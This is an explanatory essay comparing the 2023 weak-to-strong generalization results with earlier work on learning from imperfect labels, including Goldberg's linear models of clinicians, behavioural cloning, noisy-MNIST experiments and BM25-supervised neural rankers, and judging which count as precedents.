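# Which earlier results on learning from imperfect labels anticipated the 2023 weak-to-strong findings

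## The 2023 experiments and how to judge a precedent

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable machine learning model learns from a less capable model's labels and becomes more accurate than that model. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "positive" for a film review. The name dates from December 2023, when Burns, Izmailov and colleagues published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They reported the effect in language models of the GPT-4 family, on almost every task and at almost every model size they tried.

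The team, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise future AI systems. Developers steer current systems largely by having people rate their outputs, which works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones, but a rater can't do that for a million lines of unfamiliar code. The team had no superhuman system to experiment on, so it used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place of the superhuman system. *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), OpenAI's plain-language announcement, acknowledged the obvious expectation that the large model would simply learn the small one's mistakes. The team hoped it would do better, because if the large model had already learned the relevant ability, the small model's labels would only need to show it which task to perform.

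By 2023, statisticians had been studying classifiers trained on wrong labels for decades. The survey *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) cites Peter Lachenbruch's 1966 paper on misclassified samples in discriminant analysis, a classical method for sorting cases into groups, and Dana Angluin and Philip Laird's 1988 paper on learning from noisy examples. Whether such work already contained the 2023 findings depends on where the experiment's labels came from, what kind of mistakes they contained, and what the student model had learned before training on them.

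### The set-up

All the models in the main experiments start out pretrained, meaning that they have already learned to predict a large body of text. Finetuning is further training on one particular task. For each task the team took these steps:

1. Split the dataset in half and finetune a small model on the true labels of one half. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Run the weak supervisor on the other half and keep its predictions. These are the weak labels. The supervisor never trained on these examples, so its mistakes there are the ones it would make on any new data.
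3. Finetune a larger model on the weak labels. This is the strong student. When the training uses ordinary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for predictions that differ from the labels, and no corrective method, it is naive finetuning.
4. Finetune the same larger model on true labels. This is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the larger model can do on the task.

The team then evaluated all three models on test examples with true labels. The largest model had used roughly ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

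The tasks fell into three families. The first consisted of 22 public language datasets on topics such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment. The team turned each into a yes-or-no problem (is this answer to this question correct?) and balanced the classes so that guessing scores 50%. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model reads the moves that led to a position and has to produce the best next move. The supervisor was trained on 50,000 puzzles and the student on a different 50,000. The third was reward modelling for ChatGPT. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred, so the "true" label is itself a rater's opinion. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

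Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their set-up may overstate the student's performance. First, the pretraining text contains a lot of human-level work, perhaps including questions much like the test questions, so the relevant ability may be unusually easy to bring out. Second, the large models did not learn from pretraining how small models err, whereas a future system could learn very well how humans err and copy those errors.

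### Performance gap recovered

The paper's main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

PGR is 0 if the student matches its supervisor, 1 if it reaches the ceiling, and negative if it does worse than its supervisor.

The paper also includes a small vision experiment, which removes the worry about pretraining text. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The student used DINO, a family of vision models that learn from images without labels. The team froze DINO's features and trained only a linear classifier on them, using 40,000 ImageNet images with AlexNet's answers as labels, then tested it on another 10,000. AlexNet scored 56.6%. The larger DINO model scored 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels, against a ceiling of 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, a PGR of about 41.5%.

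The experiment included a second, weaker DINO model. This student reached only 60.7% accuracy, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher, at 57.8%. A higher PGR therefore does not mean a better model. PGR is also more sensitive to small changes in accuracy when the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling is narrow. One extra point of accuracy adds about 5 points of PGR for the larger DINO model and about 14 for the smaller.

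Older studies did not report PGR. Frénay and Kabán list the field's usual measures as classification accuracy, model complexity, the estimation of true class frequencies, and the precision with which a filter finds bad labels. None of these compares a student with the source of its labels. However, readers can often calculate PGR afterwards if a paper gives the accuracy of its training labels, the accuracy of the model trained on them, and the accuracy achieved with clean labels.

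A PGR of 0 is also easy to mistake for overfitting to individual data points. EleutherAI, a research group that has worked on the same problem, points out that a student scores 0 if it imitates its supervisor perfectly, flaws included, and that this differs from overfitting because PGR is measured on a separate test set. Suppose a weak supervisor mistakes sarcastic reviews for praise. A student that memorises the labels of particular training reviews may still judge other sarcastic reviews correctly, but a student that imitates the supervisor has learned its rule and will misjudge sarcastic reviews it has never seen. The noisy-label literature covers both failures, and a result about memorisation doesn't necessarily apply to imitation.

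These are the findings of the 2023 paper that may have ancestors in earlier work:

- Strong students trained by naive finetuning usually outperform their weak supervisors.
- Random errors in the labels do less harm than systematic errors that the student can easily learn.
- Students can overfit to their supervisor's errors during training, and stopping at the right moment would help.
- Larger students copy the supervisor's errors less than smaller students do.
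- A confidence loss, an added training term that rewards the student for standing by its own predictions, helps on most language tasks.
- A chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next larger one, helps on chess and does little elsewhere.
- Naive finetuning works poorly for reward models, and extra unsupervised training on the task's text improves it.
- Many existing remedies, including a loss designed for noisy labels, bring no reliable gain.

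Burns and colleagues call the chain of models "bootstrapping". In the noisy-label literature, the term also refers to a different 2014 method that mixes each given label with the model's own prediction.

### Kinds of faulty label

Some label errors depend on the example, but the simplest are random, and every label has the same chance of being wrong. With K classes and a flip probability δ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each particular wrong class with probability δ/(K − 1). For handwritten digits, with ten classes and δ = 0.2, an image of a 4 keeps its correct label 80% of the time and is as likely to be labeled 0 as 9, at about 2% each.

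Class-conditional noise depends only on the true class. For example, 15% of handwritten 4s might be labeled 9 and hardly any labeled 0, but a neat 4 is as likely to be mislabeled as a smudged one. A table with one row per true class and one column per observed label describes this noise completely.

With instance-dependent noise, the risk of a wrong label varies from example to example. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, deliberately produced such errors by degrading images and having a pool of classifiers label them. Speckle closes the open top of a 4 until it looks like a 9. Lower contrast hides a dog's fur, snout and ears, leaving a silhouette that could also be a cat's. A table of class-to-class error rates can't capture this because the error depends on the individual image.

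The names for these kinds of noise differ between papers and can mislead readers of the older ones. Frénay and Kabán call the three kinds noise "completely at random", "at random" and "not at random", where "at random" means class-conditional. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses "random" for what others call symmetric or uniform noise, and gives "asymmetric" and "label-dependent" as synonyms for class-conditional.

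A weak supervisor's errors are instance-dependent. A small model gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, and it tends to make errors that a larger model might learn to reproduce. This matters for the search for precedents because Frénay and Kabán found that most studies up to 2014 dealt only with the two simpler kinds of noise. The few exceptions placed errors in ambiguous regions, near the boundary between classes. Even two experiments with instance-dependent noise may not be alike. Islam and colleagues tested Co-Teaching and DivideMix, two popular methods for learning from noisy labels, and both failed on noise from degraded inputs in ways they did not at comparable levels of noise from fallible raters.

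Labels can also be soft or hard. A soft label is a set of probabilities, such as 70% positive and 30% negative for a lukewarm review; the corresponding hard label is just "positive". The 2023 experiments used soft labels for the language and reward-modelling tasks and hard labels for chess, where the label was the supervisor's most likely move. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the same set-up, gives the student only a hard label, the sign of the weak model's output. Hard labels discard information about which examples were close calls for the supervisor, so a theorem about one kind of label does not necessarily apply to the other.

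Two older training schemes, self-training and distillation, resemble the 2023 set-up. In self-training, a model learns from labels that it or an earlier model produced. For example, a spam filter trained on a thousand hand-labelled emails labels a hundred thousand more, and a new filter trains on those. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce another's predictions, usually so that a small model can replace a large one, as when developers compress an image classifier to fit on a phone. The 2023 set-up uses the same mechanism as distillation, but the small model supervises the large one. The aim also differs, because the large model is meant to outperform its supervisor, and reproducing the supervisor's predictions perfectly would be a failure.

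### What counts as a precedent

An earlier result has to match a 2023 finding in four respects before it deserves to be called the same result.

A precedent should have the same set-up as the 2023 experiments, in which a model learns from labels produced by something less accurate than the model could be, and researchers score it against the correct labels. A study that scores a model only on how well it fits its noisy labels cannot show whether the model became more accurate than those labels.

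The earlier effect should also run in the same direction as the 2023 finding. Some of the 2023 findings are about trends, such as how the copying of errors changes with model size, and an older paper can study the same trend and find the reverse.

It is harder to check whether an earlier result worked by the same mechanism. A student can outperform randomly corrupted labels by averaging, because the errors follow no pattern and largely cancel out. It might outperform a weak model's labels because pretraining has given it features that make the true answer easier to express than the supervisor's mistakes. Both mechanisms make the student more accurate than its labels, but a paper that demonstrates the first is only modest evidence for the second.

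Finally, a precedent's conditions should be comparable to those of the 2023 experiments. The most important are the kind of label noise, the gap in ability between labeller and student, whether the student was pretrained, and whether it also saw true labels. Burns and colleagues used the last two to distinguish their work from Furlanello and colleagues (2018) and Xie and colleagues (2020). In those papers the student was at least as capable as its teacher, but it started from random weights and had access to true labels.

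There are four possible verdicts. A direct precedent showed the same effect under comparable conditions. A partial precedent showed the same effect under different conditions, which include any known difference in mechanism. A contrary precedent showed the opposite effect. "No precedent" means that a search found nothing comparable. This last verdict is the most fragile, because one overlooked paper can overturn it.

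Identifying a precedent does not imply that later researchers copied it. The sociologist Robert Merton observed in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the history of science contains thousands of cases in which researchers working independently made similar discoveries. Merton also used the term adumbrationism for the mistake of reading a new idea back into old texts that do not contain it.

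That second mistake is the greater danger because the literature is so large that someone who already knows the answer can find a match for almost anything. Frénay and Kabán alone cite both proofs that label noise lowers the accuracy of linear classifiers and experiments in which some ways of combining classifiers withstand noise much better than others. A reader could quote the proofs to make the 2023 result look surprising, or the experiments to make it look familiar.

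Philosophers of science have long debated a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) defines predictivism as the view that evidence supports a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it, meaning that the evidence was already known. According to *State of the field*, a review of that debate, predictivists mostly grant that accommodated evidence still provides some support. They care about whether the scientists had the evidence in view when they built the theory. A theorem from 1988 looks safe by that standard because nobody could have fitted it to an experiment from 2023, but picking it out of hundreds of papers after learning how the experiment came out is also a kind of accommodation.

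A partial remedy is to ask what else the older result implies, especially whether it would have predicted the failures in the 2023 paper. Naive finetuning recovered little of the gap on reward modelling. PGR fell as the student grew on chess, although it rose on the language tasks. When the team wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt, which made copying it trivial, the gains almost disappeared. The theory that learners simply average away the mistakes in their labels fits the language results well, but it gives no reason to expect any of these failures. An older result that also specifies when a student will reproduce its supervisor's errors is a much better candidate for a precedent, even if its experiments look less like OpenAI's.

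## Students that outperform the labels they were trained on

The most basic 2023 finding is that naively finetuned students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing of model sizes. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the performance gap recovered (PGR) was more than 20% even when the supervisor was very weak and the student had used many orders of magnitude more compute. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. For example, if the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%, a PGR of 20% puts the student at 66% and a PGR of 50% puts it at 75%.

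The chess results were more mixed. Students of the smallest supervisors gained almost nothing, but the performance gap recovered (PGR) could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For reward models, PGR was usually only about 10%.

The 2023 team found that students could outperform their supervisors, and remarked that it is "not obvious why this should happen at all". A theoretical follow-up, *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024), called the result "somewhat surprising". However, psychologists had found something very similar by 1970.

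### Linear models of clinicians

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) wanted to improve expert judgement where nobody can collect the right answers. To test his method, he needed a case where the answers were known, so he reanalysed data from the psychologist Paul Meehl. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate each of 861 psychiatric patients on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, based on the patient's scores on 11 scales of the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. All the patients had clear diagnoses, 47% of them psychotic and the rest neurotic.

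For each clinician, Goldberg fitted a linear regression that predicted the clinician's ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the true diagnoses in the fitting, so this was training on weak labels, with the clinician as supervisor and an 11-weight formula as student. He then correlated the clinician's ratings and the formula's predictions with the true diagnoses.

| Source of the ratings | Correlation with true diagnosis |
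| --- | --- |
| Best linear formula, fitted to the diagnoses | .46 |
| Most accurate model of a clinician | .43 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians | .35 |
| Model of that average | .33 |
| Typical model of a clinician | .31 |
| Typical clinician | .28 |

For 25 of the 29 clinicians (86%), the model was more accurate than the person it imitated. Goldberg also compared models and clinicians on profiles that had not been used to build the models. Models built from half of the profiles were more accurate than the clinicians 86% of the time, and models built from only a tenth were more accurate 72% of the time.

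The gains were small. With the best linear formula as the ceiling, the typical model recovered about 17% of the gap, (.31 − .28) / (.46 − .28). That is not far below the low end of the PGRs Burns and colleagues found on language tasks in 2023, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because this one uses correlations instead of accuracies.

Goldberg's explanation was that clinicians are inconsistent. They get tired, bored and distracted, and may rate the same profile differently on different days. A regression keeps the clinician's average policy and discards the fluctuations. It also discards any real insight that a linear formula can't express, such as a combination of two scores that matters only when both are high. Goldberg adapted an existing equation to weigh these two effects:

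model's validity − clinician's validity = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

"Validity" means correlation with the true diagnosis. Rₛ measures how well a linear formula predicts the clinician's ratings, and Rₑ measures how well a linear formula can predict the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the predictions of these two formulas. C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and it is positive if the clinician has some valid non-linear insight. The first term is the gain from consistency, and the second is the loss of insight. For the typical clinician, the gain was about .07 and the loss about .05, so the model's validity was higher by roughly .03.

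The equation also explains the one clear failure, in which the model of all 29 clinicians' average rating was slightly less accurate than the average itself. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the gain from removing the rest was only about .04, while the loss of insight was about .05. I think this is the best evidence in the paper that the models outperformed the clinicians by removing random error.

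Goldberg called his ideas "hardly novel". He cited a 1961 study by Douwe Yntema and Warren Torgerson in which people learned to judge 180 combinations of size, shape and colour. One subject's judgements eventually correlated .84 with the correct answers, and a linear model of that subject's judgements reached .89, even though the experimenters had deliberately chosen a rule that was far from linear. He also quoted a 1965 warning by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that if judges share a misconception, a model of their judgements will reproduce it. So both the effect and its main limitation were in print nearly sixty years before the OpenAI paper.

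### The clean-up effect

The same thing happened when computer scientists began training programs to imitate skilled operators, a technique called behavioural cloning. Sammut (1996), in *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning*, reviewed the early applications. Donald Michie and colleagues first demonstrated the technique in 1990 on the task of balancing a pole. Two years later Sammut, Michie and two colleagues applied it to a flight simulator. Three people each flew the same route 30 times, from take-off to landing, while the simulator recorded up to 1,000 control actions per flight, for a total of about 90,000 events.

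The researchers then used C4.5, a program that learns decision trees (nested if-then rules), to predict each pilot's actions from the state of the aircraft. They treated the three pilots separately because each had a different flying style. They divided the flight into seven stages and built four trees for every stage, one each for the elevators, rollers, thrust and flaps. Finally, they used the trees to fly the simulated plane.

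The resulting autopilots flew very smoothly. The researchers called this the "clean-up effect", and Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, explained it much as Goldberg had explained his result. A pilot's log contains many spurious actions, some from inconsistency and some from correcting lapses of attention. C4.5 prunes its trees by cutting off branches that fit only a few odd examples. If a pilot once drifts off course and yanks the stick back, that action matches little else in the log, so pruning removes the branch that would reproduce it.

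Other groups had similar success. Tanja Urbančič and Ivan Bratko (1994) cloned the behavior of people who had learned to operate a simulated container crane, where the hard part is putting down a load without letting it swing. According to Sammut, the clone outperformed its trainer. Kerr and Kibira (1994) used examples from 200 shifts to clone the decisions of a human scheduler who assigned workers to stations in a telephone factory. In 25 simulated shifts with random disruptions, the clone did at least as well as the human. Sammut doesn't say by how much the clones outperformed people in the flying and crane experiments, so it is hard to tell how large the clean-up effect was.

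There are two reasons to be careful with this precedent. First, the researchers in the flight experiment increased the pruning step by step until the autopilot could no longer control the plane, then kept the smallest trees that still worked. Their students learned only from the pilot's actions, but the researchers chose among them by performance at the real task, which Burns and colleagues would count as cheating. Second, the clones could fail completely in situations that the training flights had not covered, although adding turbulence to the training simulator helped.

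A more fundamental difference is that in all these studies, including Goldberg's, the student was much simpler than its supervisor. A formula with 11 weights is too simple to reproduce the errors a clinician makes on a bad day, and so is a heavily pruned tree for a pilot's lapses. The 2023 students were much larger than their supervisors and had plenty of capacity to copy their mistakes, so simplicity can't explain why they outperformed them.

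### Why random errors cancel out

Neural networks with enough capacity to memorise wrong labels can also outperform them. Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, came to this subject through medical images, where doctors who graded the same eye scans agreed with each other only 55.4% of the time, and a doctor who graded the same scan twice agreed with the earlier grade 70.7% of the time. In a section titled "Beating the Teacher", they showed that labels of that quality need not put an upper limit on the accuracy of a network trained on them.

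For the demonstration, they used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with known labels. They trained a small convolutional network on 50,000 images and tested it on another 10,000. Before training, they randomly changed some of the labels to one of the other nine digits. They did this only once per experiment, so the network could not average away the errors by seeing the same image with different labels.

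| Training labels that are wrong | Network's test error | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.01% | (ceiling) |
| 50% | 2.29% | 97% |
| 80% | 8.23% | 91% |

The last column is calculated from the other two by treating the corrupted labels as the supervisor. When 80% of the labels are wrong, the supervisor's accuracy is 20%, the student's is 91.77% and the ceiling is 98.99%, so the student recovers 91% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Naive finetuning recovered far less on all three families of tasks in 2023.

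The reason is simple enough to derive. Take a problem with two classes, 0 and 1, and let p be the probability that the correct label for a given input is 1. Now flip every label with the same probability r, where r is less than one half. An observed label of 1 is either a true 1 that survived or a true 0 that flipped, so the chance of observing a 1 is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = (1 − 2r)p + r

The probability of a positive observed label, r + (1 − 2r)p, exceeds ½ exactly when (1 − 2r)p > (1 − 2r)/2. Since 1 − 2r is positive, this is the same as p > ½, so the more common observed label is always the more common true label. With r = 0.3, a film review that is positive with probability 0.9 gets a positive label 66% of the time, and one that is positive with probability 0.2 gets a positive label 38% of the time. A student that learns to predict the more likely observed label therefore predicts the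 more likely true label in both cases.

Random errors are harmless only in the limit of unlimited data, because they multiply the distance from one half by 1 − 2r, and the student then needs more examples to determine which side an input is on. At r = 0.4 the distance falls to a fifth of its original value. The number of examples needed grows with the inverse square of the distance, so the student needs about 25 times as many.

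In the classic formal result, from 1988, Angluin and Laird proved that a learner given enough examples will find a nearly correct rule by picking the one that disagrees with the fewest labels, as long as each label's chance of being flipped is below one half. Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), extended the theory to cases where the two classes have different flip rates, and showed how to correct the training loss if those rates are known.

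With ten classes, the labels can be much worse. If 80% of labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, an image of a 4 keeps its correct label 20% of the time and gets each of the nine wrong labels about 9% of the time. The correct label remains the most common until 90% of labels are wrong. This fits Guan and colleagues' finding that the network's error rose catastrophically only when the labels were extremely unreliable.

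They also suggested estimating how many noisy labels are worth one correct label by comparing how much information each carries about the truth. For ten equally common digits, a correct label carries 3.32 bits. A label that is wrong half the time carries 0.74 bits, and one that is wrong 80% of the time carries 0.064 bits. By this measure, the 50,000 worst labels were worth a little under 1,000 correct ones, which makes an error rate of 8% much less surprising.

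Guan and colleagues said their conclusion holds "provided the teacher's errors are random", a condition that a weak supervisor of the 2023 kind does not meet. A small finetuned model gives the same answer every time it sees the same question. In the notation above, r is 0 on the questions it gets right and 1 on those it gets wrong, so repeating a question will not reveal a mistake. The student can still benefit from averaging, but only across different questions that it treats as similar. For example, a supervisor might misjudge a few negative reviews because each contains a cheerful word. A student whose features group reviews by their overall meaning will put these among many correctly labeled negative reviews and learn the majority label for all of them. If the supervisor is wrong about most of a group, the student will learn the wrong answer for the whole group.

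### Learning from a search formula

A closer precedent comes from 2017, when researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, used labels with systematic errors. The labels came from BM25, a standard formula that scores a document by how often the words of a query occur in it, with more weight for rare words and a correction for the document's length. BM25 makes the same mistakes every time. For example, if a query contains "car" and a relevant document says only "automobile", "automobile" adds nothing to the document's score.

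Dehghani, Zamani and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Ranking Models with Weak Supervision*, trained neural networks on scores from BM25, with no human judgements of relevance. They used BM25 to score the top 1,000 documents for each of more than six million real queries from the AOL search engine's logs. They then tested the networks on separate queries that had human judgements, 250 for a collection of news articles and 200 for a large collection of web pages.

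The team tried three kinds of input and three training objectives. The table gives the results on the news collection in mean average precision, which is higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the ranking. BM25 itself scored .250.

| Input to the network | Predict BM25's score | Learn which of two documents BM25 prefers | Predict the probability of that preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
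| The statistics that BM25 uses | .196 | .194 | .219 |
| Word counts | .214 | .221 | .225 |
| Learned word vectors | .242 | .281 | .284 |

Only two of the nine networks beat their supervisor, BM25, but both did so clearly. The best improved on BM25 by 13% on the news collection and 35% on the web pages, where it scored .139 against BM25's .102.

The seven failures are also useful. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with related meanings can have similar vectors. Networks that learned such vectors could match a query to a document that used different words. Networks that received only BM25's statistics could at best have copied BM25, but they failed to do so. Their error fell almost to zero on the training queries but stayed high on held-out queries, which BM25 had also labelled, so these networks had memorised particular examples without learning the formula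 behind the labels.

The training objective mattered because BM25's exact scores are less reliable than its ordering of documents. A network trained on preferences only has to put the better document first, so small errors in the scores often make no difference, whereas a network trained to reproduce the scores has to fit those errors too.

Dehghani and colleagues trained a student more flexible than its supervisor, using labels with systematic errors and no true labels, but the student lacked useful pretraining. With word vectors pretrained on Google News and held fixed, the best network scored only .188, far below BM25. Pretrained vectors helped as a starting point when training data was scarce, but with enough data a random start did just as well. The students' advantage seems to have come mainly from the number of weak labels, whereas Burns and colleagues attributed their students' advantage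 to what the models had already learned in pretraining.

The size of the gain is also hard to compare with the 2023 results, for two reasons. At test time the networks only reordered the top 2,000 documents that BM25, their supervisor, had retrieved, so their results partly depended on BM25. And nobody had human judgements for millions of queries, so there was no equivalent of the strong ceiling, which is needed to calculate PGR.

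*Passage Ranking with Weak Supervision* (2019) used BERT, a pretrained language model, as the student. Trained without any true labels, the BERT rankers beat BM25 by a large margin on all three datasets tested, and on two of them they beat the best earlier fully supervised systems. This is the nearest match to the 2023 result that I know of. The main difference is that the labels combined several sources, including ranking formulas and measures of similarity in meaning. The combined labels may have been better than BM25 alone, so a student that beat BM25 did not necessarily beat its own labels.

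By April 2023, the effect was familiar enough in the field that *Generalized Weak Supervision for Neural Information Retrieval* described it as background. The paper then used each trained ranker to label data for the next one.

### When the errors are not random

The results on search show that random errors are not necessary for a student to improve on its supervisor. Charikar and colleagues later proved a theorem that helps to explain why. It concerns tasks where the answer is a number, and measures error as the average squared difference between two sets of predictions:

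student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the misfit is 3, the student's error is at most 7.

The theorem requires no assumptions about the supervisor's mistakes, but it requires strong ones about the student. The student must choose from a convex set of functions, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in the set. All linear formulas on a fixed set of features form such a set. The set must also contain the true answer, and the student must find the function in it closest to the supervisor's labels. The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The supervisor is a point outside the set, the student is the nearest point inside, and the truth is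 another point inside. The angle at the student is at least a right angle, so the squared distance from supervisor to truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. If the truth is only approximately in the set, or the data is limited, the theorem still holds with extra error terms.

Goldberg had already published a close relative of this result. He noted that if a linear formula could predict the diagnoses perfectly, so that Rₑ = 1, the model would always beat a clinician with any positive validity. The second term of his equation then vanishes, and the model's advantage becomes G(1 − Rₛ), which grows as the model fits the clinician less well and is zero if the fit is perfect. This is the same relationship between gain and misfit, expressed in correlations instead of squared errors. Goldberg interpreted the misfit mainly as human inconsistency, but the algebra also holds if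 the misfit is a stable mistake that the model cannot express.

That reading fits the 2023 experiments better than averaging does, although the theorem doesn't strictly cover them. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions, not numerical predictions, and finetuning changed the whole network, so the set of possible students was not convex. The theorem's assumptions could also fail. A student that can express all its supervisor's mistakes, and has enough data to learn them, will have no misfit and no gain.

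### Students with access to true labels

Two better-known cases of students outperforming their teachers are limited precedents. In *Born-Again Neural Networks* (2018), Tommaso Furlanello and colleagues trained a network on the predictions of an earlier network of the same design, and the second network outperformed the first. Qizhe Xie and colleagues (2020) had an image classifier label a large collection of extra images, then trained an equal or larger "noisy student" on these and the original labelled images. The student outperformed the classifier. But the students in both studies also had true labels and could learn some corrections directly from them, so their success doesn't show that the teacher's labels were enough. Burns and colleagues were also interested in much larger gaps in ability, which they compared to a third-grader supervising a twelfth-grader.

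### Verdict: partial precedent

Research before 2023 had firmly established that a student can outperform its labels, and I don't think this should have surprised anyone who knew the literature on clinical judgement or search. I still classify the precedent as partial, because each earlier study differs from the 2023 experiments in a way that could affect the result. The 2019 BERT study comes closest to a direct precedent, and comparing its student with the combined labels it trained on could settle whether it is one.

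I have not found evidence in earlier work that the effect is so regular. Dehghani and colleagues needed the right input and objective to beat BM25, and most of their networks did worse. Burns and colleagues used ordinary finetuning on 22 language tasks and a very wide range of model sizes, and the student nearly always outperformed its labels.

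## Random and systematic label errors

A student's performance can depend on which labels are wrong as well as how many. In an appendix to the 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues kept label accuracy fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. Students far outperformed labels with random errors but barely outperformed labels whose errors were easy to reproduce.

### Same accuracy, different errors

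The main comparison used SciQ, a dataset of science questions. The team ran the questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and saved its internal features, a long list of numbers for each question. Supervisors and students were both linear classifiers (logistic regressions) trained on these features. Students had all the features, while each supervisor had only the first 10 to 1,000. A student could therefore match any supervisor by giving the extra features zero weight. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with true labels and then produced hard labels for another 13,000.

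Students trained on these labels were hardly more accurate than their supervisors. On test questions, each student agreed with its supervisor much more often than the supervisor was right, so it had learned the supervisor's errors along with its correct answers. Agreement was still below 100%, which the team attributed to limited data and a mild penalty on large weights.

Next the team replaced the supervisors' labels with the true ones and flipped enough of them at random to match each supervisor's accuracy. These labels were between 57.6% and 84.5% correct. This time the students were substantially more accurate than their labels.

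A third version combined the two by adding random flips, at rates of up to 10%, to the labels of the 300-feature supervisor, which was about 80% accurate. The student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips. It had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, much as Goldberg's formulas removed a clinician's inconsistency but would have kept any misconception.

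The team also finetuned full language models on labels with six error patterns. In each case the number of errors equalled the weak supervisor's, and the wrong labels fell on:

- the examples that the weak supervisor really got wrong
- random examples
- the longest prompts
- the shortest prompts
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was most confidently correct

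PGR varied so much between these patterns that the team's charts for three datasets use a scale from −100% to 100%. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training and never learned them. When the errors fell on the longest prompts, students learned them very quickly, presumably because a model can detect length without understanding the question. The weak supervisor's real errors were in between, with students often improving at first and then beginning to copy them.

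Burns and colleagues did not treat the good results with random errors as encouraging. They pointed out that it is trivial to choose errors that a student model will overcome, and that randomly flipped labels look nothing like the mistakes people would make when supervising a superhuman system.

### Why the averaging argument fails

If errors are random, so that every label has the same chance r of being flipped, and r is below one half, then the more common label for each question is the correct one. More generally, let r(x) be the chance of a wrong label on question x. The more common label for x is correct if r(x) is below one half and wrong if it is above. A flexible student with unlimited data will therefore be wrong on exactly those questions where r(x) exceeds one half, whatever the average error rate.

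All four labellers in this table are wrong 30% of the time on a yes-or-no task:

| Labeller | Student's error rate with unlimited data |
| --- | --- |
| Wrong with probability 0.3 on every question | 0% |
| Always right on 25% of questions, wrong with probability 0.4 on the other 75% | 0% |
| Always right on 70% of questions, always wrong on the other 30% | 30% |
| Always right on 60% of questions, wrong with probability 0.75 on the other 40% | 40% |

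The last student is less accurate than its labels because, on the hard questions, the labels are right a quarter of the time, but the student always gives the more common answer, which is wrong.

A finetuned weak supervisor belongs in the third row, since its r(x) is always 0 or 1. More data only teaches the student more of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues likewise concluded that unlimited training on weak labels should produce perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. Soft labels don't change this, because a supervisor that gives the wrong answer a probability of 80% will do so every time, and the student will learn to do the same.

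A student can improve on a deterministic supervisor only if the student has limited data or can't easily express the supervisor's errors. Whether errors count as random therefore depends on the student as well as the labels. If a student's features don't capture the pattern in the errors, the errors will act like random noise for that student and largely cancel out, but another student might predict the same errors perfectly.

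In its most extreme experiment, the 2023 team made the weak supervisor's errors easy to predict. They ended every prompt with a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked what the student thought. The labels were the same as in the original language tasks, errors included, but the student could now predict every label by reading one word. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with naive finetuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own predictions. A few tasks still showed a real gain with the confidence loss.

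### What the older theory predicted

Theorists had reached a strong result on random errors a year before the OpenAI paper. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy despite uniformly random label errors, without any corrective method. The proof applies to networks whose estimates of the class probabilities converge on the right values as data accumulates. It also requires an error rate below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes, so the limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

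Instance-dependent errors had received less attention, but the concept needed to understand them already existed. In their survey *Classification in the Presence of Label Noise*, Frénay and Verleysen (2014) defined the probability of a labelling error for a given input and true class, which is the r(x) used above. They warned that errors can be concentrated in particular regions even when the average error rate is almost zero. A deterministic supervisor is a limiting case of their most general model, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. However, the survey treated label errors as random and independent of one another, and most of the results it collected covered milder cases.

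Even random label errors can leave a student less accurate than its teacher. One study in the survey showed that this can happen with the single-unit perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks, when an "absent-minded" teacher flips labels at random and the student treats them all as correct. Burns and colleagues found the opposite with random flips.

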